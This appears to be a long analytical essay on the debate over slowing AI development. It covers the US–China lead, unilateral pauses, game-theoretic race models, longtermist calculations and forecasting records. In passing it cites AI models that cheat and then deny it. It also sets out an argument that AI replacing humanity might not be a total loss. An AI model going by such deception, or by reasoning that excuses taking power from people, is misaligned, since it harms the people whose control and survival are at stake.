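Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. Amodei had designed his plan to use up no more than the American lead, so his critics were turning his own argument against even a limited slowdown. Karpf, who objects from the other direction, thinks competition for customers and investors drives the race and that regulation could change those incentives. Anthropic was itself preparing to sell shares to the public, and told investors that its potential market was worth at least $30 trillion a year in revenue.

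 The figure covers all the spending that Anthropic might compete for and is not a forecast of its own sales.

### How long is the lead?

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. Amodei has a stake in this estimate, because a short lead strengthens the case for export controls and against a pause.

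Comparing released models can also give the wrong idea of who leads and by how much, since companies often hold models back for testing. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but released it in March 2023. If an American company waits seven months to release its best model and a Chinese company releases its own immediately, an apparent American lead of six months is really 13. The hidden part of the lead matters because companies can use unreleased models to build better ones.

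A developer can also lose its lead overnight if someone steals its trained model. This is one reason security matters to people on both sides of the argument. A developer that plans to pause to work on safety needs to know that a rival can't copy the system it is holding back.

Bauschard asks what a country would be leading in. The United States could have the best model for mathematics while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. A country also needs minerals, engineers, energy and factories to turn a better model into military power. He thinks the important question is whether one side could do something the other could not counter, and for how long.

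His objection is good if AI keeps spreading through the economy at an ordinary pace. It is weaker if AI takes over AI research, because a few months' head start could then grow into a very large difference in capability. Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, doubts that progress will be so sudden. He points out in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) that each new generation of models has needed far more computing power than the last.

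### Spending a lead on safety

The writer Scott Alexander defends a strategy he calls "Plan C", in which companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead as they can. When AI is about to become extremely dangerous, they stop improving it and work on making it safe, and they release it just before less careful companies catch up. He would prefer a pause that everyone joins, including governments, but doubts it will happen.

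How much safety a lead can buy depends on how fast the work goes. The table starts from a launch risk of 20%.

| Yearly fall in risk | After a 6-month lead | After a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% | 10% |
| 80% | 9% | 4% |

A year's lead could therefore prevent a lot of risk if safety work went quickly, but it would not make the risk very small in any of these cases. This is Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei, who writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and says little in his November essay about international agreements. Lifland thinks getting the risks that low would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably have to slow down together.

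He recommends an early pause partly to show China that the United States is serious. If talks failed, he would have American companies go as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. So he accepts the race argument as a last resort, and his dispute with Amodei is largely over what to try first.

The lead may also last longer than it seems, because followers learn from the leader's published research and some train their models on the output of the leader's models. If a follower nine months behind could advance only half as fast without a leader to copy, it would take 18 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. If it could work just as fast alone, it would catch up in nine.

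### The dispute over stopping alone

In autumn 2026 Alexander published "Against SURA" (SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). He criticised people who say that AI companies must stop whatever their competitors do, that worried employees should resign, and that countries should restrict AI even if others race on. According to the summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander reasons that a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen. If the most careful people and companies have already left the field, he argues, humanity will be in a worse position for the race that follows.

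Decker agrees with Alexander. He thinks AI companies can reduce the danger by spending more on monitoring, or by delaying when something looks risky, but only a company with a lead has room to do either. If the leaders paused now, others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he would rather keep the lead and use it later. Mechanize, the AI company that Barnett co-founded, sponsored Decker's post, though he says his views are independent of the sponsorship.

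Saving the lead makes sense if safety research becomes more productive as AI advances, as Bostrom also expects. But this depends on Decker being right about the three years, and AI went from chatbots in 2024 to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Decker also argues that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, so a pause until then would never end. That objection doesn't apply to a pause that ends when AI systems meet a lower standard.

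Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's best point is that a global pause may fail and that people should prepare for this. He disagrees with Alexander about resignations and public warnings, which he thinks make a global pause more likely and, in moderation, may even improve the outcome if the race continues. He also puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to keep building something that might kill everyone.

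Irving says Alexander attacked a weak version of the proposal. In the version he defends, a company that pauses resumes training if nobody follows, so it gives up only part of its lead. The company can also define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with every competitor. Alexander thinks it is easier to get a company to promise that it will pause if others do. Irving replies that such a promise would require the company to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, which companies seldom do.

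The earlier example shows why a short trial pause might be worthwhile. Suppose the careful developer stops for three months, giving the rival a 2% chance of finishing first. If nobody else pauses, the overall risk rises from 10% to 10.2%. If others join and everyone uses the time to reduce the risk, it falls to 5%. The trial therefore lowers the overall risk if the chance that others will join is more than about 4%. The same pause would add more risk for a company with a lead of only a few weeks.

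Alexander later compared unilateral stopping to asking Ukraine to surrender, or one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes this reply and offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government and a second group plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the second group or arrest it too.

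Neither comparison fits exactly. A nuclear arsenal can deter an enemy without anyone firing it, whereas Plan C ends with the careful company releasing a system that might kill everyone, including its own side. In Pace's comparison, the government can arrest both groups, but no government today can stop every AI developer in the world, which is why Alexander thinks it matters who is ahead.

### Would China slow down too?

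Much of the argument about China assumes that only the United States would stop. Alexander made fun of this in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing that both countries pause and the other keeps objecting as if only the United States would. Both countries would stop training new models under the proposal but could keep using existing ones. The first speaker accepts that China might refuse, or agree and then cheat.

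China's commerce ministry dismissed Amodei's September plan for slowing AI as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Amodei's essay proposing the plan had also asked Washington to withhold chips from China, crack down on smuggling and restrict Chinese access to data centres abroad. The ministry's reaction is consistent with China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which says that AI should remain under human control but opposes forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' development of AI.

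Export controls gain time by lengthening the American lead, but they also make it harder to gain time through an agreement, because China is less likely to join one that might leave it permanently behind. China might be more willing to agree to limits that inspectors could verify if the United States offered to relax the controls in return, though the United States would give up some of its lead if China cheated.

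The United States and China have cooperated on narrower matters. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. Neither measure limits the training of more powerful models, so both are only weak evidence that China would accept such a limit.

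### When every side makes the same argument

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that anyone can use the race argument. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he says Plan C amounts to the same thing as openly nationalist calls for American dominance, since both assume that "we are the good guys" and must therefore get there first. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* similarly describes people who believe superintelligence is inevitable and conclude that their own company or country had better build it.

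Suppose two developers each believe that their own hurried launch would carry a 10% risk and the other's would carry 20%, though they can't both be right. Each also believes that the risk would be 5% if both took their time, and that if both hurried, they would be equally likely to finish first. The table shows the risk as each developer sees it.

| | The other waits | The other hurries |
|---|---|---|
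| I wait | 5% | 20% |
| I hurry | 10% | 15% |

Each developer is safer doing what the other does, whether that is hurrying or waiting. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. With these numbers, each developer should wait if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to wait. Two developers who distrust each other can therefore end up with a 15% risk when both would have preferred 5%.

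Inspections and outside evaluators could help by giving each developer a reason to trust the other. They might not be enough if the winner gains great wealth or power, because a developer that values winning highly enough will hurry even when it is sure the other will wait. An agreement then needs penalties as well as trust.

In "Racing to the Precipice" (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can move faster by neglecting safety. They found that adding teams can increase the danger, as can letting teams know about each other's progress. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that by racing in order to set a good example, Anthropic leads competitors to copy the racing too. He agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

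Countries can also race against a rival that is further behind than they think. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was winning the race to build long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had very few and the United States was ahead.

Continuing may still be the safer choice for a careful developer if its rival is more dangerous, close behind and unwilling to stop. But continuing also affects how fast the rival goes, which the simple calculation leaves out by treating the rival's risk as fixed. If the careful developer's haste raises the rival's launch risk from 20% to 30%, the careful developer has caused part of the danger it is racing to prevent.

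A race could also start a war. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if they believed American companies were close to AGI. A larger lead would give those companies more time for safety work, but it could also give China a stronger reason to attack.

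## Do future generations change the sum?

If a race between developers ended in human extinction, about eight billion people would die, and nobody would be born after them. Most of the calculations so far count only the people alive now. Counting later generations makes a delay much easier to justify, because humanity could last so long that a few decades would be a tiny part of its future.

### Ten trillion lives a second

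*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an apparent argument for haste. Stars give off energy whether or not anyone uses it. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support people with good lives, so the longer humanity takes to settle other star systems, the fewer such people will ever live.

Bostrom estimates the loss for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has roughly ten trillion (10^13) stars. If each star could support ten billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once, and every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. The loss is far larger if computers could run human minds. He assumes that a computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations per second and that running a human mind takes about 10^17. Each star could then support 10^25 minds, and a century of delay would lose about 10^38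 potential lives.

Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters more than speed, because extinction would forfeit the whole future and a delay only the first part of it. Suppose the future would contain N lives a year for T years, and a delay lasts D years:

Lives lost through the delay = N × D

Lives gained through safety = N × T × reduction in the probability of extinction

N appears in both lines, so population size makes no difference. The delay is worthwhile if D is less than T times the reduction in risk. Bostrom writes that, because galaxies last for billions of years, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. Some advocates of caution make the same point by comparing the one galaxy humanity might lose through a year's delay with all the galaxies it would lose through extinction.

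If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, a one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by one in a billion. When only people alive today count, the reduction has to be 0.75 percentage points, or 7.5 million times as much. Even if humanity had only 10,000 years left, the break-even reduction would be 0.01 percentage points, still far below the figure for people alive today.

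The discount rate matters much more. Bostrom says his conclusion can hold with some discounting, but at a rate of 1% a year, a one-year delay makes the entire future worth about 1% less. The delay must then lower the risk by roughly one percentage point to break even, which is close to the result for people alive today.

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord rejects this kind of discounting. Economists have good reason to discount money, because people who receive it later will probably be richer and need it less, but this reason does not apply to wellbeing itself. Ord also cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when others, including future generations, received a benefit.

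### A launch risk of 19% or 1%

The same 2003 paper explains why a person-affecting view leads to a different conclusion. If nobody alive today could live to see space settled, each person alive would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom ranks that loss with poverty and disease, as a very important problem but not one that overrides all others. If some people alive today might live long enough to benefit, they have a reason to want both speed and safety, and must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe.

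Bostrom's 2026 model calculates that balance, and Binder's calculates the equivalent for humanity's survival. The table compares the two models, assuming safety work cuts the launch risk by 10% a year.

| What counts | Best risk at which to launch | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of people alive today, with Bostrom's death rate | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
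| The same, with the actual death rate | 6% | None | 11 years | 20 years |
| Humanity's survival, with a background risk of 0.1% a year | 0.9% | 16 years | 29 years | 38 years |

With Bostrom's death rate, the acceptable risk is about twenty times as high for people alive today as for humanity's survival, but with the actual death rate it is only about six times as high.

Binder's model leaves out the lives that a delay forfeits. This is reasonable if the future is long, since a year's delay loses a billionth of a billion-year future, while a background risk of 0.1% lowers that future's expected value by a thousandth.

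Even someone who cares only about humanity's survival can wait too long. Waiting 94 years would lower the launch risk from 20% to 0.001%, but it would give humanity a 91% chance of reaching a safe future, compared with 96% for waiting 29 years.

### What if AI takes humanity's place?

Longtermists give great weight to how present choices affect the distant future. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) accepts that deflecting an asteroid would protect the whole future if the impact would otherwise kill everyone and leave Earth unable to produce another civilisation. He argues that AI is different, because an AI that killed everyone would presumably still exist afterwards and could build its own civilisation and spread through space.

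Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would kill eight billion people, but it would not leave the universe empty. He therefore thinks we should weigh the danger from AI against the lives that AI could save, without counting 10^23 future lives among the losses.

Barnett compares replacement by AI to the ordinary succession of generations, in which everyone alive today will die and others will take over. Utilitarians count wellbeing equally whoever has it, so he argues that they have no reason to prefer human successors as such, and that anyone who regards human descendants as a success and AI successors as a total loss must be assuming that the human species matters for its own sake. He accepts that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay, for example by arguing that AI would not be conscious or would cause immense suffering, but says that advocates of delay seldom make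 that case.

Bostrom's original paper gives this objection some support. It defines existential risk as a threat to intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include AI, and its largest estimate counts minds running on computers. But the definition also covers a permanent and drastic loss of potential, so an AI takeover that led to a worthless civilisation would still count as an existential risk.

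The objection also works only if the two civilisations are almost equally valuable. Suppose an AI civilisation were worth 99% as much as a human one. Replacement would then lose 1% of the future's value, which is still an enormous loss over a billion years. A one-year delay would break even if it lowered the chance of replacement by one in ten million. And if the AI civilisation were slightly better, the same reasoning would favour letting AI replace humanity, which hardly anyone would accept. Barnett thinks nobody has good evidence about which civilisation would be better.

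### Would AI successors have lives worth living?

One reply is that the successors might not be conscious. Bostrom has described such a future as "a Disneyland without children", with technological wonders but nobody to enjoy them. Barnett answers that this assumes, without justification, that only biological brains can give rise to anything of moral value. Many philosophers hold that consciousness depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. But even if they are right, an AI might work differently from a brain in the ways that matter, and so might not be conscious.

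Conscious AIs could also spend the future on things that have no worth by human standards. In discussions with Barnett, critics argued that future people will share our genes and much of our culture, and so will probably care about many of the things we care about. Barnett replied that developers train AI on human data, which may pass on human values too. An AI seems less likely to have inherited those values in the scenario under discussion, where it has killed eight billion people. Barnett also objected that judging an AI civilisation by human values assumes the preference he is questioning.

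Uncertainty about the value of AI successors can be a reason to wait. Suppose an AI civilisation is equally likely to be worth nothing or twice as much as a human one. If AI replaces humanity now, the future has the same expected value as a human one. If humanity first finds out which is true, it can keep its own civilisation in the bad case and create the AI one in the good case. The expected value is then 1.5 times as high, and a century spent finding out uses up only a ten-millionth of a billion-year future.

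Barnett thinks uncertainty is as good a reason to hurry as to wait, because AI might have better values than people and a delay could entrench the worse human values. But if people survive, they can still create such an AI later, whereas an AI takeover cannot be undone. The argument for waiting depends on humanity learning something useful while it waits and being willing to act on it. People are very unlikely to agree to be replaced, though they might create AI minds to live alongside them.

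### Can anyone predict the far future?

Barnett's other main objection is that nobody can foresee a policy's effects over billions of years. Experts disagree even about what a housing policy will do in the next twenty or thirty years. Hardly anyone would support a devastating war because someone had calculated that it would benefit people over the next billion years, and he thinks we should be equally wary of accepting huge losses now for the sake of the distant future of AI.

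Ord says extinction may be an exception because it could happen in our own time, it would rule out any recovery, and people could prevent it. Someone who prevents extinction does not need to know how people will live in a million years, only that their lives are likely to be good on balance. Barnett accepts similar reasoning about the asteroid, so his doubts about prediction are strongest if AI successors might be as valuable as human ones.

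He also argues that a delay may only postpone a transition to a world that AI controls. If a delay cuts the launch risk from 20% to 10%, and a successful launch keeps people safe for good, the delay permanently improves humanity's prospects. But if people will eventually lose control to AI however careful they are, the delay gains them only extra time. The long future then gives no special reason to wait, and the lives of people born in the meantime are the main thing left to weigh against the cures lost to the delay.

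### Does getting there sooner have lasting value?

Under Bostrom's argument, speed still has some value, because settling the stars earlier adds lives. Ord questions even this. He represents humanity's future as a curve. Its height at any time is the value of the world then, and the area under it is the value of the whole future. Advancing all progress by a year moves the curve one year to the left, and delaying progress moves it to the right.

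The effect depends on what eventually ends humanity. If the end comes on a fixed date, for instance when the sun burns out, advancing progress replaces some time at today's level with the same amount of time at the final level:

Change in value = (final yearly value − present yearly value) × years advanced

But progress might itself bring about the end, for example through the invention of a weapon that destroys civilisation. The end then comes sooner too, and humanity simply loses some time at today's level:

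Change in value = −present yearly value × years advanced

Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), also by Ord, compares this to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

Neither formula includes the length of humanity's future, but the benefit of preventing extinction grows with that length. Ord calculates that if humanity lasts a million years, advancing progress by a year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in humanity's chance of surviving near-term dangers. By the same calculation, raising that chance from 80% to 81% is worth as much as advancing progress by about 12,500 years.

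Faster progress can matter far more if it changes the risk of extinction. Suppose it spares humanity one year of a 0.1% annual background risk. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, avoiding that risk is worth about a thousand times as much as reaching the benefits a year earlier. So for someone who counts future generations, protection from other catastrophes is a much better reason to hurry than earlier cures or wealth, provided that hurrying does not add more launch risk than the background risk it avoids.

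Ord describes himself as an advocate of progress and does not conclude that it is bad. He argues that historical evidence of rising living standards cannot settle whether progress is good, because it does not show whether progress will also shorten humanity's future. He is also open to advancing some kinds of progress, such as better institutions or moral understanding, and not others.

### Giving weight to both views

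Barnett also rejects the impersonal view on moral grounds, because once 10^23 possible people count, the eight billion who exist hardly affect the result. One critic of Bostrom's 2026 paper made the opposite complaint, that if only existing people count, earlier generations should have risked humanity's whole future for a slim chance of immortality.

Bostrom had planned to analyse the impersonal view as well, but says in a note to readers that he left it out because the paper was already long and that he may never get round to it. He told critics that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament", where imaginary delegates for different moral theories bargain over what to do. This would prevent a theory from winning just because it involves the largest numbers.

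He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. His critic replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if the people alive were happy.

Whether people consider human extinction uniquely bad seems to depend on how they are asked. In 2019 the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues asked people to compare a catastrophe that killed 80% of humanity with one that killed everyone. Most did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked plainly, but most did when told that humanity would otherwise have a very good future.

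In a simple calculation of what a compromise might look like, the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Each launch date gets two equally weighted scores, one for the life expectancy of people alive today and one for humanity's chance of survival, both measured as a share of the best achievable. With Bostrom's death rate, the best launch date is just under six years away, when the risk is 11%. People alive today lose about 3% of the years they could have expected, and humanity's chance of survival rises from 81% to 89%. With the actual death rate, the best date is about 16 years away, when the risk is under 4%.

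## Are AI's possible benefits and dangers held to the same standard of evidence?

Any estimate of how much harm delaying AI would do depends on forecasts of whether AI will cure ageing and whether it will kill everyone, neither of which has ever happened. Each side accuses its opponents of accepting one forecast too easily while demanding proof of the other.

### Two charges of a double standard

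Barnett holds AI's dangers to a stricter standard of evidence than its benefits, which is what advocates of caution complain about. He dismisses deception by AI as only a logical possibility, and so a poor basis for policy. Yet he counts nearly a billion deaths against a ten-year delay, assuming that AI would have prevented them. Nobody has shown that an AI-designed drug can slow ageing in people, so the cures he assumes are also only a possibility so far.

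Barnett makes the opposite charge. Yudkowsky has described how an AI might kill everyone with molecular machines at least as sophisticated as living cells. Barnett replies that anyone who takes this seriously should take equally seriously what such machines could do for the sick.

Both forecasts have some early evidence, such as rentosertib's small trial for the cures and models that cheat and then deny it for the danger, but neither is close to proven. Expected-value reasoning doesn't require proof. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone should count 410 million expected deaths, but will count none if they ignore the danger until it is proven. Similarly, dismissing the cures as science fiction leaves out up to 62 million deaths for each year of delay.

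Some people argue instead about who has the burden of proof. Mowshowitz places it on those who want to build a technology that might kill everyone, while Barnett starts from a presumption that people should be free to innovate. People can reasonably want stronger evidence before taking an irreversible step. But someone who raises their estimate of the probability of extinction because extinction would be so terrible, and then multiplies that estimate by eight billion deaths, has counted the severity of extinction twice.

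### Could an AI that can kill everyone also cure ageing?

Barnett argues that almost every account of AI causing extinction assumes an extraordinarily capable system, and that such a system could do just as much good. He is right about much of this. An AI that could build machines to rival living cells would be far better at biology than today's scientists, so it would be strange to doubt that it could discover new medicines. Someone who fears superintelligence therefore can't consistently dismiss the idea that it could advance medicine.

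Even under the same standard of evidence, cures and extinction may not be equally likely or equally easy to bring about. A treatment for ageing must repair many kinds of damage without harming the patient, while a weapon needs only one way to kill. The smallpox virus, which nobody designed, killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and eradicating it took 184 years from the first vaccine. But killing everyone would be much harder than killing millions, so the comparison does not show that extinction is easy to cause.

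Some dangers also require less capable AI than Barnett assumes. A terrorist might make a deadly virus with help from an AI far weaker than superintelligence. Likewise, some medical benefits require only modestly capable AI, as rentosertib suggests.

The biggest weakness in the argument is that an AI won't necessarily do what it is able to do. A surgeon knows how to kill, but patients are safe because the surgeon wants to help them and the hospital checks the work. A superintelligence would likewise be safe only if it were aligned and had safeguards against misuse.

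### The steps to a cure and to a catastrophe

One way to compare the two forecasts fairly is to break each into steps and multiply the probabilities:

Chance of cures = P(powerful AI) × P(safe, if powerful) × P(treatments pass trials in time, if safe) × P(treatments reach patients, if they pass)

Chance of extinction = P(powerful AI) × P(misaligned or misused, if powerful) × P(everyone dies, if misaligned or misused)

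Each probability after the first is *conditional*, meaning it assumes the earlier steps have happened. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Step | Cures | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build powerful enough AI | 60% | 60% |
| The AI is aligned and nobody misuses it | 80% | – |
| The AI is misaligned, or somebody misuses it | – | 20% |
| Treatments pass trials in time for people alive today | 50% | – |
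| Treatments reach most patients | 60% | – |
| The AI, or the person misusing it, kills everyone | – | 25% |
| **All steps together** | **14.4%** | **3%** |

Cures are almost five times as likely as extinction in this example, but a short delay can still be worthwhile. If powerful AI arrives, the chance of cures is 24%. A one-year delay then causes at most about 15 million expected deaths (62 million × 24%). The delay would prevent as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowered the chance of extinction from 5% to about 4.8%.

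People can disagree about these figures without applying a double standard. Someone who expects hospitals and regulators to delay new treatments will lower their estimate of the chance of cures without changing their estimate of the chance of extinction, while someone who thinks alignment is easier will raise the first and lower the second. If the chance that AI is safe rises from 80% to 90%, the chance of cures rises to 16.2% and the chance of extinction halves to 1.5%.

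It is a double standard to list every obstacle on one side and few on the other. A misaligned AI might also need laboratories, raw materials and enough time before people noticed what it was doing. Dividing a forecast into many steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Eight steps with an 80% chance each have a combined chance of only 17%. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, and put his overall chance at about 2%. Trump won the nomination, and clearing one hurdle had made him more likely to clear the next. A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of separate steps has to allow for that effect.

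### Doubting powerful AI lowers both chances

Cures and extinction both depend first on powerful AI arriving. Jones makes this point about growth, arguing that AI is most likely to threaten humanity's existence in the same circumstances where it could greatly raise living standards. In the example above, cutting the chance of powerful AI from 60% to 10% reduces the chance of cures to 2.4% and the chance of extinction to 0.5%. Cures are still almost five times as likely as extinction, and the break-even point for a delay, if powerful AI arrives, doesn't change.

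Jones's first model shows the effect of being sceptical about only AI's benefits or only its dangers. How long society runs the AI depends on the yearly growth from AI divided by the yearly risk of extinction, which he calls the "A.I. Benefit-Cost" ratio. With a ratio of 10 (10% growth and a 1% risk) and a risk aversion of 2, society runs the AI for 4.5 years.

A sceptic who thinks AI is only half as powerful might halve both the growth and the risk estimates. The ratio of growth to risk stays at 10, so society runs the AI for nine years and accepts the same total risk for the same total gain. If the sceptic halves only the growth, the ratio falls to 5 and society should never switch the AI on. If the sceptic halves only the risk, the ratio rises to 20 and society should run the AI for 11 years.

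Someone who thinks powerful AI is very unlikely should care more about the effects of ordinary AI, such as modest growth, better software and fraud. They should also expect delay to matter much less, both for curing ageing and for preventing extinction.

### Can survivors learn from past technologies?

Barnett also appeals to history, saying he can't think of a society that was clearly right, in hindsight, to slow down before a momentous change. He doubts that Britain would have done better to industrialise more cautiously. New technologies have usually been worth having, but people have sometimes ignored warnings that turned out to be right. In 1925 American public-health experts warned that lead in petrol would poison people. Oil companies kept adding it, and drivers could still buy leaded petrol somewhere in the world until 2021.

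An extinction could not appear in this history, because nobody would have been left to record it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, point out that any observer will find that their species has survived so far, however dangerous the world is. They therefore looked for evidence that does not depend on survival. If cosmic catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe struck. Earth formed relatively late, which suggests that such catastrophes are rare. But this method covers only dangers unrelated to human activity, so it can't estimate the danger from a new invention.

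*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who rely on past frequencies will systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that destroy observers. The forum post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* considers whether the same bias applies to failed predictions of doom, since nobody would survive to remember a correct one.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), where he compares two studies of a Mediterranean diet. In the first, a researcher looks for ten people who eat this way and have reached 100. None of them has died of a heart attack, but this is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher picked survivors. In the second, the researcher picks ten young people at random and all of them reach 100, which is good evidence for the diet. Thomas thinks humanity's position need not be like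 the first study. Nothing guaranteed that people would still be here, so their survival is evidence that deadly events are rare.

Thomas's argument seems right, but it gives little reassurance about AI. Suppose all technologies that could kill everyone have the same chance of doing so, either 10% or 0.1%, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. If humanity survived 20 such technologies, the probability that the 10% figure is correct would fall from 50% to 11%. If it survived only three, the probability would fall to 42%.

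The second case is closer to the truth. Nuclear weapons, and perhaps engineered viruses, are among the few inventions that could plausibly have threatened everyone. The excellent records of lifts and anaesthetics are almost no evidence about extinction, because neither could ever have caused it. Thomas himself notes that there is little evidence to use when a catastrophe would come from a new technology.

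Near misses provide some further evidence, because people survive to study them. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Incidents like this suggest that the nuclear age has been more dangerous than the absence of nuclear war since 1945 implies.

### Is the present pace the right one?

People often prefer an option just because they already have it, a tendency called *status quo bias*. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with reliable service preferred to keep it, and only 6% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those other customers, 58% preferred to keep their own service, and only 6% wanted the more reliable one.

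Bostrom and Ord propose detecting this bias by asking people who think it would be bad to increase something whether it would be good to reduce it. Anyone who thinks both changes would be bad should explain why the present level is best. Most possible levels are not the best one, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were.

The test applies to the speed of AI progress. Someone who opposes a two-month delay because up to 10 million people could die should be asked whether AI ought to arrive two months sooner. If they hesitate because safety researchers would have less time, they agree that time for safety work is valuable, and they need a reason to think researchers now have exactly the right amount. Someone who opposes speeding AI up should likewise explain why they would not slow it down.

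Barnett wants faster progress and Lifland wants slower progress, so both pass the test. It can't be used to decide which of them is right, but it is a challenge to anyone who treats the current pace as a neutral starting point.

Competition and investment set the pace of AI development, and there is little reason to expect that pace to be the best one for humanity. It could be too fast because AI companies don't bear all the risks they create, or too slow because they receive only a small part of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2% of the value of their innovations.

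Bostrom and Ord also describe a *double reversal test*, which takes account of the costs and risks of making a change. Applied to AI, it can support either side:

- An earthquake destroys chip factories, and governments pay for new ones to keep AI on schedule. Later the old factories reopen, and progress is about to become faster than before. If governments should not then close the new factories, there is a good case for having built them even without the earthquake.
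- A better chip is about to speed AI up, and governments impose a waiting period between models to keep the pace steady. Later the chip proves faulty. If governments should not then lift the waiting period, there is a good case for having imposed it even without the chip.

The answers still depend on how much someone expects from cures and from safety work. Bostrom and Ord accept that a defender of the status quo can sometimes pass the reversal test, for example by showing that a change would be expensive or that its expected losses exceed its expected gains. They add that the test is less decisive for very large changes, so it suits a two-month delay better than a permanent ban. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought and that they missed another way to pass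 it.

### Most forecasters expected too little

Forecasting records provide better evidence about the first step, the arrival of powerful AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

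Todd was among those who guessed too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Less than two years later, AI had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous such problems.

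A few forecasts were too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked *AI 2027*, their own group's scenario of very rapid progress. They found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised that estimate to about 75%.

These results should make people more confident that powerful AI will arrive, perhaps soon. But they are not direct evidence about cures or catastrophe, because a mathematics score can't show whether a drug will pass its trials or an AI will remain under control. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now. So AI's abilities can grow much faster than expected without an equally surprising effect on the economy.

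The later steps are also harder to forecast. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unclear whether they can do as well on conditional questions, such as how the election result would affect the stock market. Forecasting most of the steps to a cure or a catastrophe means answering conditional questions.

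Todd's findings raise doubts about the superforecasters' estimate, made in an earlier tournament, of a 0.38% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. Some may have given a low figure because they expected AI to progress slowly. Suppose they put the chance of powerful AI at 20% when it should have been 60%. Correcting this would triple their estimate of the chance of extinction to about 1.1%, but it would also triple their estimate of the chance that AI cures ageing.

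### Powerful AI in a slow-moving world

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take a position between the two sides. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They criticise AI executives who promise a century of progress in a few years while ignoring what happens after a discovery. They are surprised that some of the industry's strongest critics make the same assumption and focus on slowing AI's capabilities.

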